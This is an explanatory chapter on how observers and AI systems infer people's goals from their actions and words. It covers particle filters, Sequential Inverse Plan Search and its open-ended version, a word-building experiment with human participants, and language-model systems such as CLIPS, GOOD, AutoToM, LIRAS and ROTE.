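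### Keeping a small set of guesses

A particle filter keeps a small weighted set of hypotheses, called particles, and updates it as evidence arrives. In the kitchen example, an observer could start with ten particles in proportion to the prior: six for the snack, three for tea and one for the headache tablet. When the friend opens the drawer that holds the tablets, the observer does two things:

1. Multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the action, which is 0.2 for the snack and tea and 0.9 for the tablet. The snack now has 44% of the total weight, tea 22% and the tablet 33%, as in the exact calculation.
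2. Draw ten new particles from the old ones, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the weight. On average, 4.4 will be for the snack, 2.2 for tea and 3.3 for the tablet, and all ten start again with equal weights.

The second step, resampling, saves the observer from spending effort on goals that the evidence has nearly ruled out, but it can lose a good guess by chance. If the observer had resampled once before the drawer opened, the chance of drawing no tablet would have been 35% (0.9^10), and after two rounds it would have been 51%. Reweighting cannot bring a lost goal back, for the same reason that a prior of zero stays at zero. Many particle filters therefore include a rejuvenation step, which changes some of the particles or adds new ones.

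In *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing*, Levy, Reali and Griffiths used these failures to explain why people misread certain sentences. Their particles are partial analyses of a sentence, and they treat the number of particles as a rough measure of the reader's working memory. One example is "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped". It means that someone brought the woman a sandwich and she tripped, but nearly everything before the last word suggests that she brought it. With 20 particles, 83% of runs still had a workable analysis at "kitchen", but only 17% had one at "tripped". Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. A sequence of actions can also be a garden path if it first suggests the wrong goal.

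Readers also find it harder to recover from a misreading when the misleading part of the sentence is longer. "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is confusing, and "While the man hunted the deer that was brown and graceful ran into the ..." is more so. The extra words give little evidence about who was hunting what, so exact Bayesian inference does not easily explain the difference. A particle filter that resamples after every word can explain it, because each resampling may discard the correct analysis. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, proved that resampling inherently produces this effect.

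### Planning only as far as the agent does

A particle filter reduces the number of goals an observer considers at once, but the observer still has to simulate a plan for each. Many earlier methods worked out what an agent should do in every possible situation, including ones that would never come up. *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by modelling the agent with fast route-finding programs, of the kind common in robotics and video games. In one example, a simulated drone flies around an enclosure that has an opening at the bottom. Its goal is probably outside, since it could have flown straight through the opening to reach a goal inside. If something blocks the opening, the same path no longer looks indirect, and a goal inside becomes more plausible.

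*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) combines a similar idea with a particle filter in a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS assumes that agents plan a little at a time. An agent searches for a route until it has used up a limited search budget, then sets off towards the most promising point it has found. It plans again when it reaches the end of this partial plan or when something unexpected happens.

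Each particle in SIPS holds a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The observer checks each new action against the plan and plans further only if the agent has gone past the end of the plan or departed from it, so most particles need little computation at most steps. If too few particles carry most of the weight, the algorithm resamples. An optional rejuvenation step can then reintroduce a goal that now looks close, or replace a plan from about the point where it stopped matching the agent's behaviour.

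The assumption about planning also changes how an observer interprets mistakes. In one of the 2020 test scenes, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It picks up one key, sets off, then turns back for the second. The exponential rule treats every step as a separate choice with its own chance of error, so an observer using it can easily dismiss the turn back as another random error. A method that used this rule still gave a yellow gem a high probability after the agent had turned back. SIPS switched to the blue gem, because an agent that wanted it but had not planned far enough ahead would go back for the second key. In another scene, the agent uses its only key too early and can no longer reach the blue gem, but SIPS infers that the blue gem was the goal. A helper needs to be able to infer goals from failed plans, because people often need help when their plans have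 failed.

In a pilot study, eight people judged ten such paths. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the output of SIPS and at 0.51 with that of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that tries to compute the best action in every situation for each goal. The table compares the two methods on simulated agents. "Correct" means the share of cases where the true goal ranked first three quarters of the way through.

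| Task | Possible goals | SIPS: correct | SIPS: seconds per step | Older method: correct | Older method: seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi carrying a passenger | 3 | 67% | 2.6 | 92% | 0.2 |
| Maze with doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 0.9 | 33% | 154 |
| Stacking blocks into words | 5 | 91% | 4.2 | 56% | 64 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 28 | 5% | 1,069 |

The older method was better at the taxi task, which has only 125 possible states. In the maze and the server task it did no better than guessing, because it ran out of time before its calculations settled. These rows therefore show that computing everything in advance is impractical, not that the method's answers would have been wrong. A version that knew beforehand which situations would come up was about as accurate as SIPS, but a real observer would not have this information. SIPS also did fairly well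 when five people controlled the agent, ranking the right goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in the block task. Later versions of the software process between 10 and 75 actions per second on a single processor, according to Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement*.

SIPS still needed a list of goals, and none of the lists had more than 20 entries. The main tests used ten particles per goal, so a longer list meant more particles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues pointed out that the space of human goals is "easily infinite" and suggested using grammars or programs to represent it.

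### Adding goals along the way

The 2024 algorithm, open-ended SIPS, starts without any candidate goals. It repeats the following steps after every action:

1. Look at the latest action and the present state of the world, and propose N new goals.
2. For each new goal, simulate how an agent with that goal would have planned from the beginning.
3. Give each new goal a weight, which is the joint probability of the goal, the simulated plans and everything observed so far, divided by the probability of proposing that goal.
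4. Update the simulated plans for the goals already in the set, and multiply their weights by the probability of the latest action.
5. Resample the old and new goals together, keeping only N of them.
6. Merge any identical goals by adding their weights.

The observer keeps a weighted list of at most N goals. When N is 2, it considers two new goals and at most two old ones after each action, whereas exact inference in the largest block scene has to track 807 goals. The observer must check each new goal against the earlier actions as well as the latest. In principle, this makes the total work grow with the square of the number of actions, but reusing earlier calculations keeps the growth closer to linear.

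In the first step, the observer uses subgoals to propose goals. If someone has boiled a kettle, an observer who knows which things people tend to do together can quickly guess that the goal is to make tea. In the notation of the goal grammar, the observer has seen A and proposes "A and B", choosing B according to how often it accompanies A. Looking up this association takes about the same time however many goals exist, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people could do it too.

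In the block task, a subgoal is part of a word. The algorithm proposes goals using a simple statistical model of English spelling, which predicts each letter from the few letters next to it. It first checks the tower that the agent has just added to. If that tower looks like part of a word, the algorithm completes the word. Otherwise, the agent may have moved a block to reach one underneath, so the algorithm tries to make a word using one of the blocks below. If that fails too, it picks any tower on the table, favouring those that look most like words.

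To measure how much a tower looks like part of a word, the algorithm compares the tower's probability under the spelling model with that of an equally tall tower of random letters. For example, if the real tower is nine times as probable as the random one, the algorithm completes it 90% of the time.

### Why the weight includes a division

A goal that comes to mind easily will be proposed often, whether or not it is likely to be right. Dividing each proposed goal's joint probability by its proposal probability corrects for this. Suppose tea and soup explain a friend's actions equally well and have equal priors, so they have the same joint probability, say 0.06. The friend has filled the kettle, which makes an observer think of tea three times as often as soup. The table shows the average result of 100 proposals.

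| | Times proposed | Total weight without dividing | Weight of each copy after dividing | Total weight after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 75 | 75 × 0.06 = 4.5 | 0.06 / 0.75 = 0.08 | 6 |
| Soup | 25 | 25 × 0.06 = 1.5 | 0.06 / 0.25 = 0.24 | 6 |

Without the division, the observer would conclude that tea was three times as probable as soup because it came to mind more often. Bonawitz and Griffiths described this distortion. In the block task, common words would also be favored twice, because the spelling model learns from the same word frequencies as the prior.

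However, the correction can only help goals that are proposed. If the observer makes just two proposals, there is a 56% chance that both are tea, in which case soup gets no probability. When one proposal is tea and the other is soup, soup gets 75%. Averaged over many pairs of proposals, soup gets 34%, which is better than the 25% it would get without the division but still well below the correct 50%. A filter with very few particles therefore remains biased towards the goals the observer is most likely to propose.

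### When "ink" no longer suggests "pink"

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a tower that reads "ink" to show why it helps to check proposals. An observer who sees someone build it may well guess "pink". Then the person puts a T on top of the P. An observer who relies on spelling alone has no reason to give up on "pink", because a P would still complete the word. But someone who wanted that word would have picked up the P, and now has to take the T off before using it.

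The numbers below are invented to show how the algorithm would handle this case with two particles. Suppose that the T had been sitting on an L. Someone spelling "link" would have to move the T, but could put it anywhere. After the first action, the algorithm proposes "pink" twice. After the second, it proposes "pink" once and "link" once.

| Candidate | Prior | Probability of the first action | Probability of the second action | Proposal probability | Weight |
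|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pink", two copies from the first step | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.0001 |
| "Pink", proposed again | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| "Link", new | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

In each row, the weight of one copy is the prior times the two action probabilities, divided by the proposal probability. "Pink" has twice the prior of "link" and three copies, while "link" has one, but "pink" ends up with only 12% of the total weight. When the algorithm draws two particles from this set, "pink" disappears in 78% of runs.

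The new candidate also has to account for the first action. If it had to explain only why the T was moved, the algorithm could switch to a goal that explained the latest step but not the earlier ones, much like the simple heuristic in the maze experiments.

### A word game with no list of answers

To test the model, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 100 people in the US animations of an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell a word. It could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could make. Each animation paused several times so that participants could enter as many guesses as they liked and remove any that no longer seemed likely. A correct guess earned a bonus of ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which discouraged people from listing every word they could think of.

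There were 16 scenes, and each participant saw eight of them, so 50 people saw each scene. The scenes fell into four equal-sounding but quite different conditions:

- In some, the agent built the word more or less in order, so completing the visible letters was enough.
- In others, the visible letters suggested words that the agent's actions made implausible, as with "pink".
- Garden-path scenes began with actions that suggested a wrong word but turned out to be preparation for the real one.
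- The remaining scenes used longer or less common words, such as "aft", "chump", "wizard" and "banish".

The researchers left out responses in which a participant never changed their guesses (36 out of 800) or only added to them (139). They compared people's guesses with open-ended SIPS and two simpler alternatives. One was exact inference over every dictionary word the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words, depending on the scene). The other used the proposals without checking them against the actions.

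The similarity measure divides the probability that two distributions share by the total area they cover. If one person splits their probability equally between "pink" and "link", and another between "pink" and "sink", half of their probability overlaps and the score is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. Identical distributions score 1.

| Compared with people's guesses | Similarity | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
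| Open-ended SIPS, 2 to 50 particles | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0.08 to 0.95 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 7.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30 to 0.32 | under 0.01 |
| Other people | 0.44 | |

The hybrid was the closest to people, especially the version with only two particles. It was also about 90 times faster than exact inference on the same laptop, and no less accurate. Averaged over the scenes, exact inference gave the true word a probability of 0.15, and the hybrid gave it 0.15 to 0.18, depending on the analysis and the number of particles.

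The clearest evidence that people check their guesses comes from the scenes with implausible alternatives. In one, the visible letters left "make", "fake" and "take" as candidates until the agent put the M on top of the F. Someone who wanted "fake" would not cover the F, and someone who wanted "make" would not put the M there. Participants, exact inference and the hybrid all moved towards "take", while the proposals alone did not. Across all such scenes, people and the hybrid were considerably more accurate than the proposals alone.

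The overall advantage of the hybrid is less certain. Its lead over exact inference is at most 0.05, and the researchers chose several of its settings, including how it proposes goals, to match the same participants. When it proposed goals by completing a random tower instead of starting with the latest one, its similarity with two particles fell to 0.29, below that of exact inference. So the experiment supports combining checking with a sensible way of proposing goals, but it doesn't show that any fast source of proposals would work.

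The scores for two and 50 particles differ by only about 0.01, so the result does not mean that everyone literally keeps two words in mind. The stronger argument for a small number is that people's answers varied a lot, and the two-particle version matched this variation best. One run might settle on "pink" and another on "link", as two participants might, while exact inference gives the same answer every time.

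Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much computation it takes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues calculated the reward each method would earn after subtracting a penalty for every hypothesis it had to track or check. Exact inference always did worse than the hybrid by this measure. The proposals alone could do better than the hybrid if the penalty for simulating plans was high enough, but checking was worthwhile across a wide range of penalties.

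### Early guesses that stick, and words nobody thinks of

In the garden-path scenes, exact inference was much less certain at the start because it gave some probability to every word that the first few actions allowed. People and the hybrid tended to commit earlier to words that completed the visible letters. In one scene, both still gave a lot of weight to "atom" and "custom" after eight actions because of the agent's earlier moves. The proposals alone changed too readily, because they keep no record of earlier guesses and each new tower could replace those guesses at once.

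People's early guesses persisted longer than those of the hybrid with many particles. The algorithm proposes new goals after every action, so it soon has alternatives to a mistaken first guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people think up new possibilities only when they see a need to, and that they may also forget earlier actions. Either would save effort, but an observer whose current guess seems to fit reasonably well might never look for a better one.

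The word "chump" caused a different problem. The agent's actions were also consistent with more familiar words, such as "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a noticeable probability after ten actions, despite its low prior as a rare word. Most people did not think of it until the twelfth and final action, and in most runs the two-particle hybrid did not propose it before then either. Strong evidence can overcome a low prior, but if an observer rarely thinks of a goal, that evidence may have no effect until someone or something suggests the goal.

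### People's prior was flatter than word frequency

The researchers based their prior on how often words occur in English text, then used tempering to adjust how strongly it favoured common words. Of the five settings they tried, raising every frequency to the power of 1/4 matched people best. Under this prior, a word that occurs 10,000 times as often as another is only ten times as likely to be the answer. The raw frequencies matched people much less well, and adding more particles could not make up for it.

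People have good reason to think this way, since "the" is among the most common words in English but hardly anyone setting a puzzle would choose it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people's expectations about word games are much broader than everyday usage. They suggest that a prior based on people's own guesses might match even better.

Some of the flatness may come from how the experiment recorded people's answers. Participants could list words but not rank them, and the analysis gave every word on a list the same probability. If someone thought "pink" was ten times as likely as "link" but listed both, the analysis would treat them as equally likely. The fitted prior probably also reflects which words came to mind most easily. The figure of 1/4 applies to this task and measurement method, and there is no reason to expect the same value for requests to an assistant. But the result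 shows that frequencies from one setting can be a poor prior for another, even when the possible goals are the same words.

### Inferring a goal from a single scene

Sometimes an observer sees no actions. If they walk into the kitchen and find the friend standing by an open drawer, they have to infer both how the friend got there and what the friend wants. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a fast method for this problem in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*.

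The likelihood of a scene under a goal is an average over all the journeys an agent with that goal might have made. Each journey is weighted by how sensible it is and how likely a snapshot is to catch the agent in the observed position. If the snapshot could have come at any moment, the chance of it catching the agent at a given step is one in ten for a ten-step journey and one in 50 for a 50-step journey. Shorter journeys through the observed position therefore count for more.

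An earlier method simulated whole journeys from possible starting points and threw away those that missed the observed position, which was most of them. Even on a grid of 7 by 7 squares, it used more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal. Chandra and colleagues start from the observed position instead, and simulate one path forwards to the goal and another backwards into the past. They borrowed the idea from computer graphics, where programs trace light rays back from the camera because few of the rays that leave a lamp would reach it.

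When tracing a path backwards, the algorithm is more likely to choose earlier positions from which the agent would probably have moved to the present one. It then adjusts the path's weight to correct for this bias, as open-ended SIPS does when it divides by the proposal probability. After each step, it stops with some probability, and it adjusts the weight again so that long paths are not undercounted.

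The researchers tested this on grids with gems, mazes with keys and doors, and a block task in which a fire alarm interrupts someone who is spelling a word. They recruited 200 people for each experiment. With only ten simulated journeys per goal, the method's answers correlated strongly with people's judgments. In one maze, an agent stands next to a green key, and both people and the algorithm infer that it wants the blue gem, which it can reach only with that key.

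Ten journeys are not always enough for a precise answer. Chandra and colleagues measured how much probability they would have to move to turn each ten-journey estimate into the method's 1,000-journey estimate. This was about 3% on the simple grid with two entrances, but 36% in the block task. The earlier method's figure in the block task was 98.5%, and it often produced no usable journeys.

Chandra and colleagues' method proposes possible pasts but still checks every goal on a list, so its running time grows with the number of goals. Open-ended SIPS proposes the goals but has to see the actions. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling goals too, with a method similar to the one Dasgupta and colleagues used to model people, which moves from one hypothesis to the next. An observer that could propose both goals and pasts could see the friend by the drawer and consider only a few goals, each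 with a few ways the friend might have got there. None of these studies tested that combination.

### Goals that the proposals miss

Guessing words is open-ended for the participants, but it is a simple case of goal inference because a dictionary contains all the answers, every answer is a row of letters, and the agent builds it from visible parts. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Zhi-Xuan describes SIPS as scaling to hundreds of possible goals. A goal grammar produces far more goals, even with only three places.

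Proposing a full goal from the parts an agent has already achieved works naturally for "and" and "then", because the agent achieves one part before the other. It works less well for "or". If someone would have been happy with either tea or coffee and drinks tea, their actions don't show that coffee was also acceptable. The method also has little evidence to use before the agent has achieved anything. A friend who has just stood up has not yet done anything that would show whether they want a snack or a headache tablet.

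The proposals in the block task also depend on rules that the researchers wrote for towers of letters. The rule about blocks underneath, for example, draws on why people move things out of the way. A kitchen task would need different rules and statistics about which subgoals go together. The researchers suggest that language models could supply the statistics for a wider range of activities.

The filter can only find goals that its source of proposals generates. In theory, the weights lead to the correct posterior as the number of particles grows, but only if every goal that could be right has some chance of being proposed. A word outside the dictionary, such as the name of the agent's cat, would never be proposed, however many particles the observer used.

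An observer can at least notice when none of the candidates fits. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a particle filter in a robot arm that assists a person steering it with a joystick. The robot compares the person's movements with the movement that each candidate goal would require. If the directions differ by more than 90 degrees for every candidate, the robot leaves the person in full control. It also uses the mismatch when it looks for new candidates. The check can detect a missing goal that lies in a completely different direction from the candidates, but not one that lies close to a candidate. If the person is reaching for the sugar and the robot has only the mug beside it on its list, every movement will seem to confirm the mug until the arm has almost reached the sugar.

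## Language models as a source of candidate goals

A language model is a program trained to predict text, and its training text contains a lot about what people want and how they get it. A robot with such a model could guess that someone reaching towards a mug wants the sugar beside it, even if no programmer had listed sugar as a goal. Researchers have used language models for four tasks in goal inference.

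| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest candidates | The actions or conversation so far | A short list of possible goals | The right goal is missing |
| Score evidence | A possible goal or plan, and what the person said or did | A likelihood | Nearly identical candidates get unreliable scores |
| Supply the prior | A description of the person and situation | A probability for each goal | The numbers follow the training text or the wording of the prompt |
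| Write the model of the agent | The rules of the situation and facts about the agent | Code that another program can run | The code omits or misstates a rule |

Simply asking a chatbot what a person wants combines all four jobs in one answer. If that answer is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the right goal was missing from the candidates, the evidence was weighed incorrectly or the prior was unsuitable. Most of the systems below separate the jobs and give some of them to ordinary programs.

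### Scoring an ambiguous request

People often leave out details that the listener can work out from what they are doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an early system for such requests, called CLIPS. It assumes that the person plans for both themselves and the assistant, then puts part of the plan into words. CLIPS works as follows:

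1. For each possible goal, work out a joint plan for the person and the assistant.
2. Pick out the important actions in the plan, such as handing over a key, and turn them into possible commands.
3. Use a language model to score how likely someone giving each command would be to use the words the person used.
4. Combine these scores with the person's actions.

If there is one plan per goal, the last step is

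P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

Suppose a friend takes out a bowl and asks for "a spoon", and the drawer has both soup spoons and teaspoons.

| Goal | Prior | Takes out a bowl | Asks for "a spoon" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Tea | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.06 |

In each row, 0.4 is the chance that the plan leads to a request for the right spoon. The language model supplies only the 0.5 and the 0.2. The 0.2 is lower because someone who wants a teaspoon is more likely to say "teaspoon". The words alone would make soup 71% likely, and the bowl alone 86%.

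The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a puzzle game and 25 in a household simulator. In the game, a player and a robot use keys to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. In one puzzle, the player asks for a single red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In one household problem, someone puts out three plates and asks for forks and knives, and CLIPS infers that they want three of each. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal.

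| Method | Puzzle game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, asked directly | 0.29 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | – |

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, did little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. CLIPS came close to people's average judgments about the goal, with a correlation of 0.93.

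An assistant that reasons this way has to leave its own behaviour out of the evidence. The joint plan it imagines includes moves for the assistant, so if it has stood still so far and counts that as evidence, it might conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues listed the goals for CLIPS themselves, gave them equal priors and checked every one, so the language model never suggests a goal. They acknowledge that this approach would not work with far more goals. They chose base models, which have had no further training as chat assistants, because these spread their probabilities more widely than chat models do. A model that was almost certain how people phrase a command could rule out the right plan just because someone phrased the command unusually.

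Language models can also score actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something when the two see the target design from different viewpoints, so the robot has to infer the person's view of it. For each candidate view, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares the prediction with what they did. This means the robot doesn't have to compute the best plan for every candidate, but its likelihoods are only as accurate as the model's predictions of how people build things.

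### A running list of goals in plain language

Ma and colleagues, who described the shopper whose plans for a cake kept changing, built a system called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) for such cases. It represents what the user wants as sets of goals written in ordinary sentences. After each round of conversation, GOOD does the following:

1. Propose new sets of goals or revise old ones, including goals the user has only implied.
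2. Remove sets that now look unlikely or irrelevant.
3. Compare the remaining sets in pairs, asking a language model which is more likely given the conversation.
4. Pass the likely sets to another part of the system, which acts or continues the conversation.

In the third step, the winner of each comparison gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. If the model rates both sets equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it rates both equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. A set with α win points and β loss points scores α / (α + β), so a set that has won three comparisons and lost one scores 6 / 8, or 0.75. GOOD uses this score as an estimate of the set's true win rate and acts on sets with a high score and low variance.

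These scores are not probabilities that the user has each goal. If three goals have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model always picks the more probable goal in each pair, their scores will be 1, 0.5 and 0. More comparisons also reduce the variance, so the system's confidence can increase even if the user has said nothing new.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. In one version, the candidates were four rephrasings of each option, so the right answer was always among them. In the other, the model wrote ten candidates itself.

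| Method | Right answer on the list | Model writes the list |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Asking for the likeliest candidate | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Asking for a probability for each candidate | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answering directly, without a list | – | 37% |

Comparing pairs was by far the best way to recognise the right answer, but it gave no advantage when the model had to come up with the answer first. People in the experiment with light-up blocks showed a similar gap between recognising a rule and thinking of it. The questions were not conversations, so the 33% is weak evidence of how often GOOD would miss a real user's goal.

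The researchers then tested the whole system on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, which included writing Python programs and fixing reported problems in existing software. Language models played the users, following written profiles. The two baseline assistants kept no list of goals. One saw the full conversation and the other saw only a summary. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the final task, at a slightly higher cost per round. The differences were larger for the robot and coding than for groceries, where several baskets could suit the same shopper.

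This is moderate evidence for keeping a list of goals. "At least one version" gives GOOD several chances to win, and language models both played the users and did the scoring. In a small check, human raters ranked the methods much as the language models did, with correlations of 0.99 for part of the grocery task and 0.85 for part of the robot task. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, but the scoring rules penalised any system without visible goals. A readable list is still useful because a user could cross out a mistake.

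### Deciding which mental states matter

People's actions depend on their beliefs as well as their goals. A friend who opens an empty drawer may want a headache tablet and wrongly think the tablets are there. An observer who ignores beliefs will misread the action, but modeling every belief takes a lot of unnecessary work.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, used a language model to decide what to include. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The language model suggests a few values for each relevant mental state and estimates how probable each is given the others. An ordinary calculation then combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. AutoToM rates each version of its model of the person as follows:

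utility = −(uncertainty of the answer) − α × (number of mental states)

Here α is a small penalty for each mental state. If the utility is too low, AutoToM adds another mental state or looks further back in time. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them. The question is whether she thinks the roses are fresh. The first model includes only what she saw and believes, and gives a probability of 0.50. Its uncertainty is 0.693, the highest possible for two answers, and the penalty for its mental states lowers its utility to −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds her goal and actions, which make sense if she thinks the roses are fresh.

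Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly. GPT-4o, the model it used, answered 63.4% correctly when asked directly. A version in which the researchers specified the relevant mental states by hand got 82.7%, so automating this choice lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

However, the utility formula measures confidence, not accuracy. If a poor estimate makes the wrong answer look nearly certain, AutoToM can stop at that answer. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes produces irrelevant hypotheses, assigns inaccurate likelihoods to similar hypotheses and fails to identify a relevant mental state.

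### Writing the situation as code

A new rule can change what an action means. If a key opens only one door, taking a distant key suggests that the player wants whatever is behind the nearest matching door. If keys are reusable, the player may be heading further. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, built a system called LIRAS that reads such rules and writes them as code. A model that handles both text and images produces three things:

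- a description of the objects and possible actions
- a description of the agent, including its possible goals and what it can see
- a record of what the agent did, taken from a series of images

After the language model sets up the problem, an extended version of SIPS, the particle-filter method from 2020, infers the agent's goals, beliefs or costs, starting from equal priors.

To test whether this division of labour helps, the researchers also had the language model answer the questions itself, using the code it had written. The table shows how well the answers from three methods correlated with people's average judgments. LIRAS and the version without separate inference used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fairly small model from Google. The third method was o3, a much stronger reasoning model from OpenAI.

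| What people judged | LIRAS | LIRAS without separate inference | o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which food truck a student prefers | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| How much an astronaut values different packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| How tiring the astronaut finds different ground | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Which gem a player wants, ordinary keys | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Which gem a player wants, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
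| Which gem two players want | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The small model could write a usable description of a situation but reasoned poorly from it. In one animation, people thought the player wanted gem B when each key opened one door. When they learned keys were reusable, they found A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's judgments changed in the same way, but o3 and the other models rated only B as likely.

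o3 alone did about as well as LIRAS on several tasks, including the two-player puzzles, which resemble those where GPT-4V had done so badly. The advantage of separate inference may therefore shrink as models improve. LIRAS also relied on convenient conditions. Its worlds were grids that the model could read one square at a time, and the instructions spelled out the rules and possible actions. Ying and colleagues point out that people can often work out unstated rules, for example that nobody can walk through a building.

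### Scripts instead of goals

People can sometimes predict what someone will do without inferring a goal. A driver can expect a pedestrian at a crossing to wait for the light and then walk, without wondering where the pedestrian is going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that much everyday behaviour follows routines like this. Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule.

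The prior favours shorter programs. At each step, a program predicts one action, which gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six possible actions and ε at 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. After ten steps, a program that was right nine times has 2,025 times the likelihood of one that was right seven times.

The researchers tested ROTE in a grid world where agents followed ten routines, such as patrolling or collecting blocks. In one experiment, ten people acted out the routines and another 25 predicted their next actions. ROTE predicted these actions about as well as the 25 participants did, and better than AutoToM and the other automated methods. Once written, a program could predict many steps ahead with little extra computation, and a program written for one map could also predict the same agent on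 another.

But the researchers had asked the people in this experiment to act out routines, which gives a method based on scripts an obvious advantage. ROTE did better than the human predictors on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape. The human predictors were better at anticipating someone whose goal was to move all the pink blocks to a corner.

ROTE also outperformed the other methods in a household simulator, where language models controlled the agents and the task was to predict which of 19 high-level actions came next. When the researchers forced its programs into a strict set of states and transitions, its predictions became much worse. The researchers suggest that inverse planning may suit such tasks better.

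For a helper, the main limitation of ROTE is that it predicts actions, not goals. A program could correctly predict that a friend will fill the kettle every morning. But if the kettle breaks, the helper can't tell from the program whether the friend would like coffee from a machine, a pan of boiling water or a new kettle. The program resembles the "indifferent" reading of the tea drinker, which predicts every movement without attributing any wish. Scripts are useful for staying out of someone's way, but an observer needs to know the person's goals to help when the usual routine fails.

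### Training a network on known goals

Another approach is to train a neural network on many journeys whose destinations are known. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated pedestrians, and without a language model, in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Each pedestrian had stable preferences among 24 destinations and might wrongly believe that some were closed.

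Their network takes as input ten of the pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones and part of the current path. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the partial path. The table shows how often each method's top guess, made halfway along the path, was right. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

| Method | Pedestrians seen in training | New pedestrians |
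|---|---|---|
| Most frequent past destination | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Network that sees only the current path | 28.0% | 26.5% |
| Network that also sees earlier trips | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| Network that estimates preferences and beliefs | 36.3% | 36.1% |
| Inverse planning with a prior from past trips | 34.8% | 40.4% |

The full network was clearly better than the one given only the current path, and it did just as well with new pedestrians. Its lead over the network also given earlier trips was not statistically significant halfway through the journey, but became so later. Inverse planning was better than the network for new pedestrians, and by the end of the path it was right 93% of the time for familiar ones, against the network's 56%. The comparison favours inverse planning because the method assumes that people take nearly the shortest route, as the simulated pedestrians did.

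The separate estimates of preferences and beliefs let a researcher ask what would happen if the pedestrian wanted something else. Changing the preferences to food moved the predictions towards places that sell it. Beliefs had less effect, as marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on average. A network without the belief estimates was about as accurate.

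Training this way requires thousands of journeys labelled with what each person wanted and believed. A simulator can provide such labels, but records of real people rarely do. The network replaces the hand-written model of planning but keeps the fixed list of goals, so it can't predict a 25th destination.

### What replaces the hand-built list

Language models reduce the work of setting up goal inference because a programmer doesn't have to foresee each request or write a grammar for it. LIRAS can take a new rule from the instructions, AutoToM can handle different kinds of questions without a new hand-built model for each, and GOOD can add "no dairy" in the middle of a conversation.

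It is less clear how many more goals such systems can infer, because most of the tests supplied the possible answers or a small set of objects that could be goals. GOOD came closest to an open set, but its users were simulated. Gaps in a language model's list can also be harder to spot than gaps in a hand-built one. A programmer can read a list of 24 destinations and see that the library is missing, whereas a model may include the library in one conversation and omit it in the next.

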